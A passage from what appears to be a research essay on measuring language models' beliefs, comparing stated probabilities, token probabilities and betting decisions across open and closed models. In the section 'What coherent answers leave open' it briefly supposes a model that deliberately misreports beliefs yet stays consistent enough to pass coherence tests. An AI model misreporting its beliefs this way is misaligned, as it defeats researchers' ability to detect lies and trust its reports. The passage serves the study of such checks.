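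This is the opposite of the failure in the medical tasks, where the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities lacked. One explanation is that models have a strong habit of answering questions, and deciding whether to screen a patient doesn't trigger it. The studies also used different models, and several of those tested on the exam were small or fast versions such as GPT-5 nano. Wang and colleagues add that a model's internal probability might fit its decisions better than its stated confidence does, but they couldn't check this on closed models.

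A model's decisions can test a measure of its beliefs only if those decisions vary. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o declined 56.6% of questions when a prompt warned that some might have no correct answer. Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4%, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

Giving two models the same prompt doesn't guarantee that they take the same test either. The same study told models to decline to answer whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. The prompt used for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them, Gemma declined more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. Before comparing an open model with a closed one, a researcher should check that the prompt affects both models'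 decisions.

### Why small open models can mislead

Smolin and Wilder studied seven open-weight models, from Gemma 3 4B to DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, and two closed ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Models that scored higher on a capability index were generally more coherent. This affects how to interpret the tests of stated probabilities described earlier, because many of them used open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

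If a small model's stated probabilities are a poor guide even to its own decisions, we should expect them to match its token probabilities badly too. A more capable closed model might do better, so weak agreement in small models isn't a strong reason to reject stated probabilities for Claude.

Agreement with token probabilities won't necessarily improve with capability too. Reinforcement learning could sharpen a capable model's token probabilities without changing the probabilities it states, however coherent its answers are.

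A correction map fitted on small models could also make a closed model's stated probabilities less informative. Suppose that in small models, a stated 60% and a stated 95% both go with an average token probability of 0.75, because the number stated hardly depends on the question. The map would turn both into 0.75. If a more capable closed model's 60% and 95% reflect different levels of confidence, the map would erase that difference. It is better to fit the map on the most capable open-weight models available, even if that means testing fewer models.

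It is also unclear how much of the GPT-5.6 models' coherence comes from capability and how much from OpenAI's training. Testing two closed models from one family can't separate the two influences, and the results may not carry over to Claude or Gemini.

### What coherent answers leave open

A model's text can be consistent and still misleading. For example, a model trained to deny a fact could also decline every bet on it. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests wouldn't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated model.

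Both studies concern decisions about uncertain events with two possible outcomes, and the prompt contains nearly all the evidence about each case. A capable model may work out roughly the same probability from the same patient profile every time. That consistency is useful, but it differs from a stable belief learned in training, such as one about the Great Wall. A question with many possible answers would need a different design, or a separate true-or-false statement for each answer.

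Stated probabilities may also predict a model's decisions well because the cases are easy and most models would answer them the same way. If a patient is old and has diabetes and high blood pressure, almost any capable model will state a high probability of kidney disease and recommend screening. To check for this, the researcher could predict GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions from GLM-5's stated probabilities and measure how much better Terra's own stated probabilities predict them. Song and colleagues used a similar control for grammar.

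Neither study compares text with token probabilities, so connecting decisions to the reference reading requires other studies. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) measures confidence through a game instead of self-reports. After controls for superficial features of the questions, most models' choices in the game could be predicted from their earlier token probabilities or from whether they had answered correctly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* is more directly useful because it includes stated confidence, token probabilities and decisions for the same models.

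### Running the same checks on open and closed models

The decision tests are most useful when the researcher runs them on both the open models and the closed one. For a study of lying, the prompts should be about the same kind of factual statements as the main study. The tests also need higher thresholds than the 5% to 33.3% that Smolin and Wilder used, because the simplest lie detector depends on whether a belief is above or below 50%. A bet that gains 1 point or loses 1 has a threshold of 50%, and one that gains 1 or loses 2 has a threshold of 67%.

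On the open models, the researcher also records the token reading for each statement, and can then test whether models with more coherent answers also show better agreement between stated and token probabilities. Suppose the rank correlation between the two probabilities is about 0.2 in open models with a concordance below 0.7, and about 0.7 in those with a concordance above 0.9. If the closed model has a concordance of 0.92, then its stated probabilities probably deserve more trust than the average open model's. If coherence and agreement are unrelated among the open models, the closed model's coherence is no evidence about its agreement. Even a clear relationship would be uncertain if the researcher tested only a few model families.

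Researchers can also use the open models to test the reference, which is the token reading. Yamin and colleagues point out that their method works for any way of eliciting a belief, so researchers can repeat the analysis with the token reading in place of the stated probability. If decisions add much more information to the token reading than to the stated probability, the token reading is probably the poorer measure of what guides the model. Forcing the text-only measure to match it would then make the text-only measure worse. The same comparison is possible on closed models that return some token probabilities.

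On a closed model, a researcher can observe only whether the model's decisions correlate with its stated probabilities. Open models also allow researchers to change the internal state directly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the researchers shifted Gemma 3 27B's internal state in the direction associated with high or low confidence. At the strongest settings, Gemma declined 7.0% of questions when they raised its confidence and 66.5% when they lowered it, which shows that its decisions depend on an internal signal of confidence.

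A mismatch between the open and closed models is easier to interpret than a match. If the open models bet in line with their stated probabilities and the closed model doesn't, even though its bets vary with the odds, the researcher has a good reason not to apply the open models' correction map to it. If the closed model's bets also match its stated probabilities, that gives some support for using the map, but the map's error on the closed model is still unknown.
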